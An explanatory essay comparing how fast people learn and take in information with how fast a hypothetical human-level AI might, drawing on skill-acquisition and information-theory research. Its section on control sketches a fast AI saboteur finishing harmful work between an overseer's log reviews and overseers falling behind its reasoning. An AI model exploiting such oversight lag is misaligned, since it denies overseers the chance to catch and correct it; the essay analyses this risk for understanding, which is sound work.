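# How fast people learn and how fast a human-level AI might: learning speed, information intake and what the difference means for control

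## What the thought experiment compares

A person takes about twenty years to become an adult and often ten more to master a profession. The thought experiment compares this with the time that artificial intelligence (AI) software would need if it had the same intellectual ability but not the same body. The software might think faster, read more, and pass on its skills by copying a file. The question is what these differences would change for the software and for the people around it.

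Human-level AI is the usual name for such software, a hypothetical system that can do any intellectual task about as well as a capable adult. The near-synonym AGI (artificial general intelligence) is less useful because its meaning has shifted since it spread beyond technical papers, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). In September 2026 Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same about his company's model GPT-6 Astra. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The thought experiment assumes equal ability and varies the speed, so it doesn't depend on whether either man is right.

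The figure of twenty years comes from anthropology as much as from schools. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, starts from an account of human evolution in which children need almost two decades to become self-sufficient. Medical training is an example of the ten further years. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons*, an American doctor completes a bachelor's degree, usually in four years, then spends four years in medical school and three to nine in residency. Someone who starts college at eighteen finishes between the ages of twenty-nine and thirty-five.

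A good part of this is growing up and waiting, though. The review *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* (2017) found that hunter-gatherer children are in many ways competent foragers by the end of late childhood, and that only the most complex skills, such as big-game hunting, take until adulthood to learn. *The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* (Lew-Levy et al., 2021) gives several reasons why hard skills take so long. Children in the Okavango Delta need a certain strength before they can even start practicing on mongongo nuts. Some skills have to be learned in a fixed order, so a honey collector must learn to climb before learning to cut honeycomb out of a tree. The hardest tasks also demand a great deal of experience. Taking away the body removes the wait for strength, but it doesn't obviously remove the fixed order (anyone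 has to learn algebra before calculus), and it doesn't change the need for experience. Software might get through the experience in less time, but how much experience it needs is a separate question.

### What "faster" can mean

A headline from November 2026 shows the trouble with the word. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) counts among its examples the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which AI systems helped to prove that month. But 167 years is the age of the question. Nobody knows how many hours mathematicians put into it, so dividing 167 years by a few days doesn't give the speed of anything in particular. At least four quantities hide behind "faster":

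- Elapsed time is the time on the clock between starting and finishing, pauses included.
- Experience is the amount a learner has seen or tried, in words, games, actions or hours of practice. Sample efficiency is how much skill the learner gains from a given amount of it.
- Computation is the number of elementary arithmetic steps that the work takes.
- Serial speed is how fast one train of thought proceeds, step after step.

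One learner can reach the same skill in much less time than another but need far more practice, as an invented example shows. Anna learns a board game by playing two half-hour games an evening, and she plays well after 100 evenings and 200 games. A program learns the same game by playing against itself. A thousand copies of it play around the clock, each finishing a game in 90 seconds, and they pool what they learn. After one day and 960,000 games, the program plays as well as Anna.

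By elapsed time, the program learned a hundred times faster than Anna did. By serial speed it was twenty times faster, since it played a game in 90 seconds and she took half an hour. By experience it was slower, because it needed 4,800 times as many games. If it ran on one machine instead of a thousand, it would be no worse a learner, and the number of games and the amount of computation would stay the same. But the learning would take 1,000 days, and Anna would finish more than two years earlier.

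Or suppose that the program can learn only from games against people, which take half an hour each. Each copy can then play only 48 games a day, so the thousand copies need twenty days and a thousand human opponents playing around the clock. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel generalizes this point in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026). Developers can set a thousand AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out many-step tasks without a person directing each step) to work on identical copies of a software project. But they can't rerun an election or a court case a thousand times with small changes to see which change mattered.

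The invented program is lopsided in a realistic way. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) describes computers as far quicker than brains at moving signals and testing possibilities in parallel, but far less sample efficient. Patel says current models are roughly a millionth as sample efficient as people during training. Comparing Anna with the program on computation is harder, because researchers disagree about how much arithmetic a brain does.

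### Bits, weights and context

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such answers pick one item out of 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024, and twenty pick one out of about a million. Throughput is the number of bits that go in or out per second. *Living Together* (Lawrence, 2017) uses an estimate that a person can communicate at most 60 bits per second by talking or reading, compared with billions for a computer.

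A laptop can copy an encyclopedia in seconds and be no better at answering questions afterwards, so throughput alone isn't learning. For a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learning in the full sense means a change in its weights. These are the numbers inside a neural network that set how strongly each unit influences the others, and they start out random. Developers show the network a stretch of text and have it predict the next token, a piece of text averaging roughly three quarters of an English word. Then they adjust the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After a huge number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model knows. Further training can damage that knowledge by overwriting it, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting (Transformer, *Teaching AI to learn*, 2026).

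A finished model can also learn in a weaker sense from its context, which is the text available to it during a task, including the question, any documents and its own earlier steps. If the context contains a grammar of an unfamiliar language, the model may use it right away, with no change to its weights. It loses that ability in a new conversation without the grammar. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this kind of learning as "ephemeral and memoryless". In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who keeps old memories and is aware of the present but can't form new long-term memories.

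Developers can work around the amnesia by saving records of past work and putting them back into the context. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database, where earlier tasks held clues to later ones. The model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts without any memory and 49.4% with its own past attempts in the context. The best combination of context and weight updates reached 51.6%, so nearly all of the gain came without training. However, with old attempts in the context, the model often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, and the weight updates helped to restore those habits. The runs were also short, at 21 to 44 tasks per setting. Once the records outgrow the context, only some of them can be included.

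The same model has two learning speeds, one in training and one in context, and people disagree about which matters. Patel describes the optimistic view that developers can accept poor sample efficiency in training because they train the model once and use it in billions of sessions. On this view, if a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of experience will one day fit into the context. Patel doubts that this will be enough. He argues that a store that grows with every user doesn't scale, and that people seem to compress what they learn, which helps them generalize.

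### Parallel copies

After training, a model's weights are stored in a file. Running parallel copies means loading that file onto many machines, or many times onto one, and giving each copy its own context. All the copies start with the same skills, but what one copy reads later doesn't reach the others unless it passes the text along or someone trains on the text and distributes new weights. People can't copy their skills this way. An essay in Time gives the example of someone who has learned French but can't download it to a friend.

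Training a model takes so much hardware that the same hardware can then run many copies of it. In his forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt calculated that the computation used to train GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would be enough to run about 3,400 copies of it for a year at the pace of human thought.

A thousand copies can do a thousand days' work in a day, but each has had only a day to think. How much this matters depends on the task. *Superintelligence 5*, part of a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side at normal speed would find it only a bit sooner than one. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) draws on an old result from computer science that some problems,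 such as certain simulations of physical systems, are inherently serial. Each step needs the result of the one before, so the steps can't be divided among extra machines and run at the same time.

Hardware owners can, to some extent, run fewer copies at higher speed. By Steinhardt's rule, machines that run 125 copies could instead run one copy 25 times as fast. Total output would fall to a fifth, but this may be worthwhile when the steps of a problem must be done in order or the deadline is near.

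### Converting a speed-up

A mind running k times faster than a person lives through a year in 365/k days. At k = 10 that is 36.5 days, and at k = 100 it is 3.65 days. The last column of the table below is for the case where a tenth of the year is spent waiting for something that doesn't speed up, such as a delivery, an experiment or a reply from a person.

| Speed-up (k) | One year of thought | Twenty years of thought | One year, a tenth of it waiting |
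|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 days | 20 years | 365 days |
| 10 | 36.5 days | 2 years | 69 days |
| 100 | 3.65 days | 73 days | 40 days |

As the speed-up k grows, waiting soon takes up most of the remaining time. If w is the share of the original time that goes to waiting, the year takes 365 × (w + (1 − w)/k) days. With w = 0.1, it can never take less than 36.5 days, even at the million-fold speed-up in the Bostrom passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. The essayist Gwern uses it in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, about a room where time runs faster than outside. Gwern concludes that a human visitor would get surprisingly little out of such a room, while an AI would avoid most of the drawbacks.

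The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the thinking. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) points out that people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. He adds that if a mind and its environment speed up together, the mind notices no difference. If only the mind speeds up, the world seems to slow down, so the mind makes fewer observations in each subjective year and has more time to think about each one. A year of fast thought is therefore more like a year alone in a library than a year on the job. Equal ability is also a generous assumption. Steinhardt warns against imagining a "sped-up human", because a model may fail at things that people find easy and master things that they find hard.

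### Why control enters

Someone who oversees a machine has to notice what it is doing, understand it, and act before the effect is irreversible. The oversight lag is the time these steps take. Suppose a human saboteur would need a 40-hour week to do a harmful piece of work. Software would finish it in four hours at k = 10 and in 24 minutes at k = 100. A supervisor who reads the logs every morning has several chances to catch the human, but the software may start and finish between two readings.

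Reading everything an AI thinks doesn't help an overseer much if the overseer reads too slowly to keep up. Hutter imagines outsiders who record a fast virtual society and study the recordings in slow motion, falling further and further behind. If an AI thinks k times as fast as a person, an overseer who needs as long to follow a thought as a person would need to think it falls k − 1 days behind each day. At k = 10, the backlog reaches 90 days after ten days.

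These calculations assume that the machine never has to wait and that the overseer personally checks every step. If the machine has to stop and ask before doing anything irreversible, its speed up to that point does no harm, as long as the person can judge the request. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) is less hopeful about how people will fare against AIs overall. He argues that computer hardware is faster than human minds and still getting faster, and that AIs that reach human level at a task tend to surpass people soon after, as happened in the game of Go.

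Arguments of this kind claim that software learns faster than people, that it works faster, and that people therefore lose control of it. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Whether software learns faster depends on the unit. Anna's opponent learned a hundred times faster than she did when measured in time, but 4,800 times slower when measured in games played. Whether software works faster depends on its serial speed, the number of copies, and how much of the job is spent waiting. The loss of control follows only if the machine can do something irreversible within the oversight lag, which measurements of speed can't establish.

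## How long people take to learn a skill: studies since 1897

Comparing how fast software and people learn requires knowing how long people take. Psychologists have measured this since the 1890s, when they tracked student telegraphers' progress in letters per minute.

### Telegraph operators

In March 1893 Noble Harter, who had experience with the telegraph, began studying at Indiana University how people learn Morse code. He questioned thirty-seven railway and Western Union operators, of whom seven were recognized experts and eight could barely keep their jobs. He and the psychologist William Lowe Bryan also tested students week by week, and they published the learning curves in 1897 in *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language*. Sending speed rose quickly and then levelled off. Receiving speed rose more slowly and then stayed flat for weeks, often just below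 the rate that a main line required, before it rose again. These flat stretches became known as plateaus.

Two years later, Bryan and Harter's *Studies on the Telegraphic Language* explained the plateaus with a "hierarchy of habits". They had tested a student separately on single letters, unconnected words and ordinary sentences, and by the end he received sentences fastest and single letters slowest. A beginner listens for dots and dashes, and later hears whole letters, then words. An expert takes in phrases and writes them down several words behind the machine. They argued that a learner on a plateau has almost no room left to improve the lower habit but still has to pay attention to it, which leaves no attention for building the higher one.

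Rebecca Mercuri described a similar pattern among amateur radio operators in a 2002 exchange on a mailing list about hearing. She wrote that operators hit a hurdle at about 10 words per minute, where they have to hear letters as letters, and that they have to hear words as words to pass the test at 20.

Later research gives less support to the plateaus. *Three Legacies of Bryan and Harter* (Lee and Swinnen, 1993) calls them probably the most contentious issue to come out of the telegraph work. Later researchers mostly failed to find plateaus and attributed them to poor training, according to *Strategies in Skill Acquisition* (Anglim, 2011). *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) points out that they tend to disappear when learners can rest and when someone shows them the best method at the start. Charles Watson (2002), a psychologist at Indiana writing in the same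 mailing-list exchange, thought that statistically the plateaus were mostly "in the eye of the beholder". He was more struck that the students showed no clear sign of reaching a ceiling after months of practice five or six days a week.

Bryan and Harter's hierarchy has lasted better. *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve* still cites them for the idea that skilled people control small movements in larger units.

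### The power law of practice

For most tasks, practice brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. In *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice* (1981), Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed that one formula describes this almost everywhere:

T = aN<sup>−b</sup>

T is the time a task takes on the Nth attempt, a is the time on the first attempt, and b sets how steeply the time falls. If the first attempt takes 100 seconds and b is 0.3, the tenth takes 100 × 10<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 50 seconds.

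| Attempt (N) | Time (T) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds |
| 10 | 50 seconds |
| 100 | 25 seconds |
| 1,000 | 13 seconds |
| 10,000 | 6 seconds |

Every halving costs ten times as many attempts as the one before. The first takes nine further attempts and the last takes nine thousand.

Newell and Rosenbloom drew on 15 experiments, on tasks from motor skills to memory decisions and problem solving. When they averaged the times over the participants, the power function fitted better than the main alternative, the exponential function, in all 15. Psychologists started to call the power function a law and built it into their theories of learning.

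Averaging results across people had distorted the shape of the learning curve. In *The Power Law Repealed* (2000), Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort fitted curves to each person separately in 17 data sets, and an exponential function fit most people better than a power function. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same fraction of the time that practice can still save, whereas on a power curve that fraction shrinks with practice.

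An average over several learners can misrepresent how each of them improves. In an invented example, Ben and Clara each waste 60 seconds on their first tries at a task. Ben halves his wasted time every 10 attempts and Clara halves hers every 100, so both follow exponential curves. Their average drops from 60 seconds to 43 in the first 10 attempts, a fall of 28%. Between attempts 100 and 110 it falls by only 7%, although both are still halving their wasted time at the same rates as before. By then Ben has almost no wasted time left, so nearly all the change in the average comes from Clara. Evans and colleagues describe this effect, in which everyone contributes to the early gains but only slow learners contribute to the late ones.

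Anglim found the same split in three studies of people practicing text editing on a computer, with 63, 154 and 154 participants. The power function fitted the group averages better, but the exponential function fitted individuals significantly better in two of the three studies. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, a study of training for keyhole surgery, people repeated a hand-eye exercise 69 times. Most individuals followed a simple exponential curve, while the group averages followed a more complicated one.

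Neither formula allows for a slow start. Evans and colleagues therefore added a delay, so that learning can go slowly, then fast, then slowly again. They reanalyzed the experiments Heathcote's team had used, plus one with sudden jumps, and the delayed exponential curve fit best in a clear majority of the tasks. One cause of a slow start is that people begin with a laborious method and later switch. Someone checking whether F + 9 = O first counts nine letters forward from F, and after enough practice just remembers the answer.

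People who are shown a better method still need practice to become skilled at it. Halfway through practice, Anglim gave some participants extra instruction in more sophisticated editing commands. They changed their habits abruptly, and their performance dropped sharply. After more practice they did about as well as the people who hadn't received the extra instruction.

The choice of curve matters when comparing people with machines. If a person follows a power curve, ten times more practice always brings a worthwhile gain. On an exponential curve with a floor, the gains eventually almost stop, and more practice time would then help little without a better method. On both curves people become useful long before they become very good, so any estimate of how long something takes to learn needs to specify the level of skill.

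### Stored patterns and the ten-year estimate

To find out what experts have that beginners lack, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chessboard for five seconds to a master, a good club player and a beginner, then asked each to rebuild the position from memory (*Perception in Chess*, 1973). On positions from real games, with about two dozen pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master did no better than the other two.

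So the master recognized familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one thing, rather than having a better memory in general. Psychologists call such a group a chunk. Whenever a player paused for more than two seconds while putting the pieces back, Chase and Simon counted that as the border between two chunks. The experiment had only three players, and Simon and Fernand Gobet later found that masters keep a slight advantage on random boards, which contain a few familiar patterns by accident. But the large effect on real positions has held up.

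Simon and Chase estimated that a chess master knows about 50,000 patterns, roughly the number of words a good reader knows. Learning them takes a long time. In *Skill in Chess* (1973), they wrote that nobody on record had become a grandmaster with less than about a decade of intense play, and they estimated that a master had spent 10,000 to 50,000 hours at the board. The decade is not a fixed minimum, since Magnus Carlsen took up chess seriously at about eight and became a grandmaster at thirteen.

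Estimates for ordinary competence are much lower. Anderson (1982) estimated that any significant cognitive skill takes at least 100 hours of learning and practice. In his account, a learner first has to recall facts at every step, like a driving student who recites "clutch, gear, clutch." With repetition, several steps merge into one and the facts become part of the procedure, so the driver no longer has to recall them. Anderson called this process, which in people happens only through practice, knowledge compilation, after the conversion of a programmer's text into a program that a machine can run directly.

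### The dispute over deliberate practice

The next question was whether practice explains why some people end up much better than others. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993), in *The Role of Deliberate Practice*, compared three groups of ten violinists in West Berlin: the best students at a music academy, good students there, and students training to be music teachers. They asked each violinist how much they had practiced alone at every age. By eighteen, the best had practiced for about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones 5,300 and the future teachers 3,400. In deliberate practice, as they define it, the learner works on a task chosen to improve a particular weakness, gets immediate feedback, and repeats the task.

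People can gain plenty of experience without improving. Matuschak, in *People generally develop skills to a plateau and then stop*, relates an example from 1896 that Ericsson's team used. Experienced typesetters got faster day after day once they were given daily speed tests, with no other inducement, so their usual speed had not been their limit.

The violin study had weaknesses. The violinists estimated their practice hours from memory, years afterwards, and the interviewers knew which group each violinist was in. In 2019, Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the study with interviewers who did not know the groups. The least accomplished violinists had again practiced much less than the others, but the best had not practiced more than the good ones.

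Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald had already pooled 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014). They calculated how much of the variation in performance went along with variation in practice:

- 26% in games
- 21% in music
- 18% in sports
- 4% in education
- less than 1% in professions

These percentages come from comparing people who have nearly all practiced, to see whether those with more hours are better, so they don't imply that a surgeon or a pilot could do without practice. The professions also have poorer records of hours and performance, which would lower their percentage. Ericsson objected that many of the pooled studies had counted activities, such as playing matches or attending classes, that don't fit his definition. He got a considerably larger share from a stricter selection of studies, but his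 critics replied that his definition had shifted over the years.

The chess data show more about how long people need than the percentages do. In *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (2007), Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli surveyed 104 players in Argentina. Those who became masters had needed about 11,000 hours on average, but one had needed about 3,000 and another more than 23,000. Some players had passed 25,000 hours and were still not masters. Memory errors make these figures less precise, but they would have to be enormous to produce an eightfold spread. Practice seems to be necessary for this level of chess, but the amount needed varies too much for a single number to describe human learning time.

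### Learning rates in course data

Data from teaching software seemed to show the reverse. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) analyzed 1.3 million answers by nearly 7,000 students in mathematics, science, language and computing courses. They split each course into small skills and counted how many practice questions a student needed to reach 80% accuracy in a skill. The software gave help after mistakes, so each question was also a chance to learn.

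After the usual lecture or reading, the typical student got 65% right and needed about seven questions to reach 80%. Initial knowledge varied widely, so a student at the 25th percentile needed about 13 questions and one at the 75th about 4. Speed of improvement hardly differed. A student at the 25th percentile for speed needed about 8 questions, and one at the 75th about 7.

Other data sets also showed students learning at similar rates. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, found strong support for this in a sample of more than 15,000 users of a mathematics tutor. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* used over 612,000 interactions with a chemistry course at two-year colleges and found that students with weak mathematics started lower on the mathematical topics but improved about as fast as the others.

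Part of the regularity comes from how Koedinger's team defined a learning rate. They measured improvement in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. *Critique of Paper*, a blog post about the study, compares two students. Student A starts at 75% and reaches 80% after three or four questions, while student B starts at 55% and needs thirteen questions to reach 80%. B learns slightly faster on this measure, though most people would say that A does. B gains 1.19 in log-odds, or about 0.09 per question, and A gains 0.29, or about 0.08 per question.

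The starting point also comes after the lecture, so if A learned more from the same lecture, the model counts that as initial knowledge and not as fast learning. The finding therefore covers only how much students gain from practice questions, and they may still differ greatly in how much they gain from being told something.

Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) raised a more technical objection in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*. Many teaching programs let students move on once they have mastered a skill, so quick learners leave shorter records than slow learners. The researchers ran the same model on 26 of the 27 original data sets, using only each student's first ten attempts at a skill. The estimated spread in initial knowledge barely changed, but the spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%. In nine data sets they could also analyze short and long records separately,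 and in several of these the spread in learning rates among the short records was many times the original figure. The average learning rate shifted as well, so doubling the gap between seven and eight questions would not be enough to correct it. But the claim that students learn at nearly equal rates now looks much less secure than the claim that they start from different places.

### Official training times

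The US Army reported in 1968 that its students needed 55 hours on average to reach 12 words per minute in Morse code, according to Long Island CW Club's *Differences in Student Performance* (2024). Fast learners needed 18 hours and slow ones up to 110. Few recruits know any Morse code when they start, so prior knowledge can hardly explain this sixfold difference. The club adds that the best predictor of success is how quickly a student learns the first four or five characters, which also suggests that people differ in how fast they learn and not only in what they already know.

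Even so, people learn the basics quickly. In *From perceptual to lexico‐semantic analysis*, a brain-imaging experiment, eighteen young adults who knew no Morse code studied 12 letters in six sessions within ten days. Most of the Army's 55 hours presumably went into building speed.

Languages take longer. The Foreign Service Institute, where the US State Department trains its diplomats, plans 24 to 30 weeks of full-time study for languages close to English, such as Spanish, and 88 weeks for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. It aims to get diplomats to a level at which they can work in the language, well short of a native speaker's. What learners already know can matter more than how fast they learn. Similar students need about three times as long for Japanese as for Spanish, largely because English speakers already know the alphabet and many Spanish words in some form.

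### Working memory

One limit on human learning that comes from the brain itself is working memory, which holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence and estimated that working memory holds about four chunks of information when people can't rehearse or group the material.

Steven Luck and Edward Vogel ran one of the best-known tests in 1997. They flashed a few colored squares for a tenth of a second, showed them again about a second later, and asked whether one had changed color. People were nearly perfect with up to three squares and got steadily worse with four or more. Researchers still disagree about whether this is because the brain has a fixed number of slots or because it divides a limited resource among the items, so that it remembers each one less precisely as the number grows.

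Because of this limit, learners have to take in new material piece by piece. A beginner at algebra who is keeping the rule, the sign and the last result in mind has hardly any room left to think about the purpose of the exercise. Chunks get around the limit, but only in the field where the learner has built them. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, Chase and Steve Faloon trained one student to repeat strings of digits. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79 digits instead of 7, mainly because he coded them as running times. When they gave him letters, he could repeat only about six.

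### Sleep

The brain keeps processing new memories after practice stops. In sleeping rats, cells in the hippocampus, which is essential for new memories of events, repeat firing patterns from the preceding day. Many neuroscientists think this replay gradually strengthens the memory in the rest of the cortex. If so, human learning includes some processing time that extra effort cannot replace.

*Practice with Sleep Makes Perfect* (2002), by Matthew Walker and colleagues, describes a well-known experiment in which people learned to tap a sequence of keys. After a night's sleep they were about 20% faster, without further practice, but they were not significantly faster after the same number of hours awake.

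This result has become doubtful because averaging can distort the data, as with the power law. People are tired at the end of training, so an average over their last trials makes them look slower than they could be. After a rest they are no longer tired, so they seem to have learned something overnight. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard concluded that the overnight gain disappears after correcting for such effects. There is stronger evidence that people forget fewer facts and events after sleeping than after the same time awake. Sleep probably does more to protect what people have learned than to add to it.

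### Fatigue

People can't practice all day, either. The two better groups of violinists in Berlin practiced about three and a half hours a day, with breaks and often a nap. One possible cause of this limit, not yet established, is a chemical buildup in the brain. In 2022 Antonius Wiehler and colleagues had people do hard mental tasks for more than six hours and found that glutamate, a substance brain cells use to signal each other, had built up in a part of the cortex needed for self-control. People who did easier tasks didn't show the buildup.

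People also learn less per hour when they train for longer each day. Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman tested this in 1978 with British postal workers who were learning to type. Those who trained for one hour a day learned about as much in 55 hours as those who trained for four hours a day learned in 80, but they took eleven weeks instead of four.

### Sensitive periods

A sensitive period is a stage of life when experience shapes the brain unusually strongly. Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel showed this in kittens in the 1960s. When they kept one of a kitten's eyes shut during its first months, the kitten remained almost blind in that eye because the other eye had taken over its connections in the cortex. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long did no such harm. As certain inhibitory cells mature, a mesh of molecules forms around them and stabilizes the connections, which is part of why the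 sensitive period ends. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved this mesh in adult rats and made the visual cortex changeable again.

The boundary is much harder to find for language. Joshua Hartshorne, Joshua Tenenbaum and Steven Pinker collected 669,498 answers to an online grammar quiz for *A Critical Period for Second Language Acquisition* (2018). People who start later have also had fewer years of practice by a given age, so the study used a model to separate the effect of starting late from the effect of having less practice. It estimated that the ability to learn grammar stays high until age 17.4 and then drops. The study did not establish why. The cause could be social, since people also leave school and home around that age.

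In *Critical Period Claim Revisited* (2022), Frans van der Slik and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, separating the types of learner, and argued for a steady decline instead of a sharp drop at one age. Hartshorne and Tony Chen had meanwhile found further support for the late-adolescent drop in a larger sample. Both sides agree that late starters do worse on average, but the Foreign Service's graduates show that adults can still learn a language well enough to work in it.

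The youngest learners are not always the quickest. *Associative learning via eyeblink conditioning differs by age from infancy to adulthood* compared age groups on a very simple kind of learning, in which people learn to blink at a signal. Among those who learned it, schoolchildren and adults had reached their best performance after one day, while infants still improved a lot on the second.

### Ageing

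Speed of thought is among the first abilities to decline. In *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), Hartshorne and Laura Germine found that people are quickest at simple symbol-matching tasks around age twenty, while vocabulary keeps growing into late middle age. Older people take longer to learn something new, and more practice doesn't always close the gap. In *Further Testing of Limits of Cognitive Plasticity* (1992), Paul Baltes and Reinhold Kliegl gave younger and older adults 38 sessions of training in a memory technique. Both groups improved, but at the end no older participant scored above the younger group's average.

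Experience can make up for slower reactions in a skill that people already have. In 1984, Timothy Salthouse tested typists aged 19 to 72. The older typists reacted more slowly but typed just as fast, apparently because they read further ahead in the text. An older expert may therefore do a job as well as a younger one but learn a new job much more slowly.

### Starting untrained

People store what they learn in the connections among their brain cells, and their children don't inherit it. In *A Critique of Pure Learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador pointed out that the human genome is far too small to list all the brain's connections, so it can only hold rules for growing them. These evolved rules give newborns reflexes, senses and a readiness to learn particular things, but each person still has to learn skills such as algebra and Morse code.

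In the 1960s some researchers trained animals, injected extracts from their brains into untrained ones, and reported that the untrained animals had picked up some of the training. In 1966 twenty-three scientists from several laboratories wrote in *Science* that they could not reproduce the effect. When an expert retires after thirty years, the replacement still starts with what the expert explained or wrote down, and has to repeat the practice.

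## How much information a person can take in: measurements since 1948

Practice is only part of what makes human learning slow. Information also has to get into the person, and psychologists had no unit for how fast it does so until 1948, when the mathematician Claude Shannon published *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon measured a message by how surprising it is. A message that had probability p of arriving carries

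I = −log<sub>2</sub> p

bits. The name of a random card from a full deck (p = 1/52) carries 5.7 bits, and a message that the receiver could already predict carries none.

Shannon worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories and had telephone lines in mind. Within a few years, psychologists were treating a person as a similar kind of line, with a signal entering through the eyes and leaving through the fingers.

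### Lamps, targets and tones

In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick published an experiment with two to ten lamps, each with its own key. The lamps lit in random order, and people pressed the matching key as fast as they could. More lamps made them slower, but each extra lamp mattered less than the one before. In the form that appears in *Interactive Inference* (2025), a paper on how people use computers, the response time for n lamps is

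RT = a + b · log<sub>2</sub>(n + 1)

where a is a fixed delay and b is the time that each bit takes. If b is 0.2 seconds, going from three lamps to seven adds 0.2 seconds. A year later Ray Hyman also varied how often each lamp lit. People responded faster to the frequent ones, so what slowed them down was the information in the signal and not just the number of keys. The rate came out at about 5 bits per second.

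Paul Fitts did something similar for movement in 1954. He had people tap back and forth between two metal plates with a stylus, and move discs and pins from one place to another. He varied the distance to the target, A, and its width, W, and defined the difficulty of a movement in bits as

ID = log<sub>2</sub>(2A/W)

Moving 8 inches to a target 1 inch wide counts as log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits. A target half as wide or twice as far away adds one bit, and each added bit took people about the same extra time. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a review by Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, reports that people's best rate was 10 to 12 bits per second in all of Fitts's tasks.

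George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), best known for its estimate of working memory, also showed that bits are a poor measure of how much people can hold in memory. Bits did describe the limit on identifying tones by pitch alone, where people could keep only about six apart, or 2.5 bits. Memory is limited by the number of chunks, or familiar units, rather than the number of bits. Someone who can repeat nine binary digits, which hold nine bits, can also repeat about five words, which hold about 50. An expert's chunks hold more bits than a beginner's, so any rate in bits per second applies only to a particular person doing a task they know.

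### Reading and speech

Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies for *How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (2019) and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. Converting words to bits requires an estimate of how predictable English is. In 1951, Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter and estimated that English carries about one bit per character, compared with 4.7 if all 26 letters were equally likely. At five characters per word, 238 words per minute is about 20 bits per second.

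For *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency* (2019), Christophe Coupé and colleagues recorded people reading the same short texts aloud in 17 languages. They calculated the information rate of speech by multiplying the number of syllables per second by the information in each syllable. Japanese speakers say about eight syllables a second with roughly five bits in each, while Vietnamese speakers say about five with roughly eight. The languages averaged about 39 bits per second.

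Zheng and Meister estimate that English speech carries 13 bits per second, compared with the 39 that Coupé's team found. Their estimate assumes 160 words per minute, a comfortable pace for a lecture, and Shannon's one bit per character. Most of the threefold difference comes from how redundancy is measured. Coupé's team looked at how well one syllable predicts the next, whereas Shannon's guessers could use the whole passage and everything they knew about the world.

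### Ten bits per second

Markus Meister wanted to give his introductory neuroscience class a number for how fast information flows through a person, and found that nobody had pinned one down, as he told The New York Times (2024). He and his graduate student Jieyu Zheng then collected measurements from the better part of a century. Their main example is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute:

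2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The typist's speed depends on English being predictable, because typing random letters is far slower. Most people type much more slowly than this typist. The 168,000 volunteers in the Finnish study behind the figure averaged 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same calculation.

Finger speed may be what limits typists, so Zheng and Meister looked for feats in which people take in the information first and move afterwards. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. When Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, he spent about 5.5 seconds studying the cube, so he took in about 11.8 bits per second before making any solving moves.

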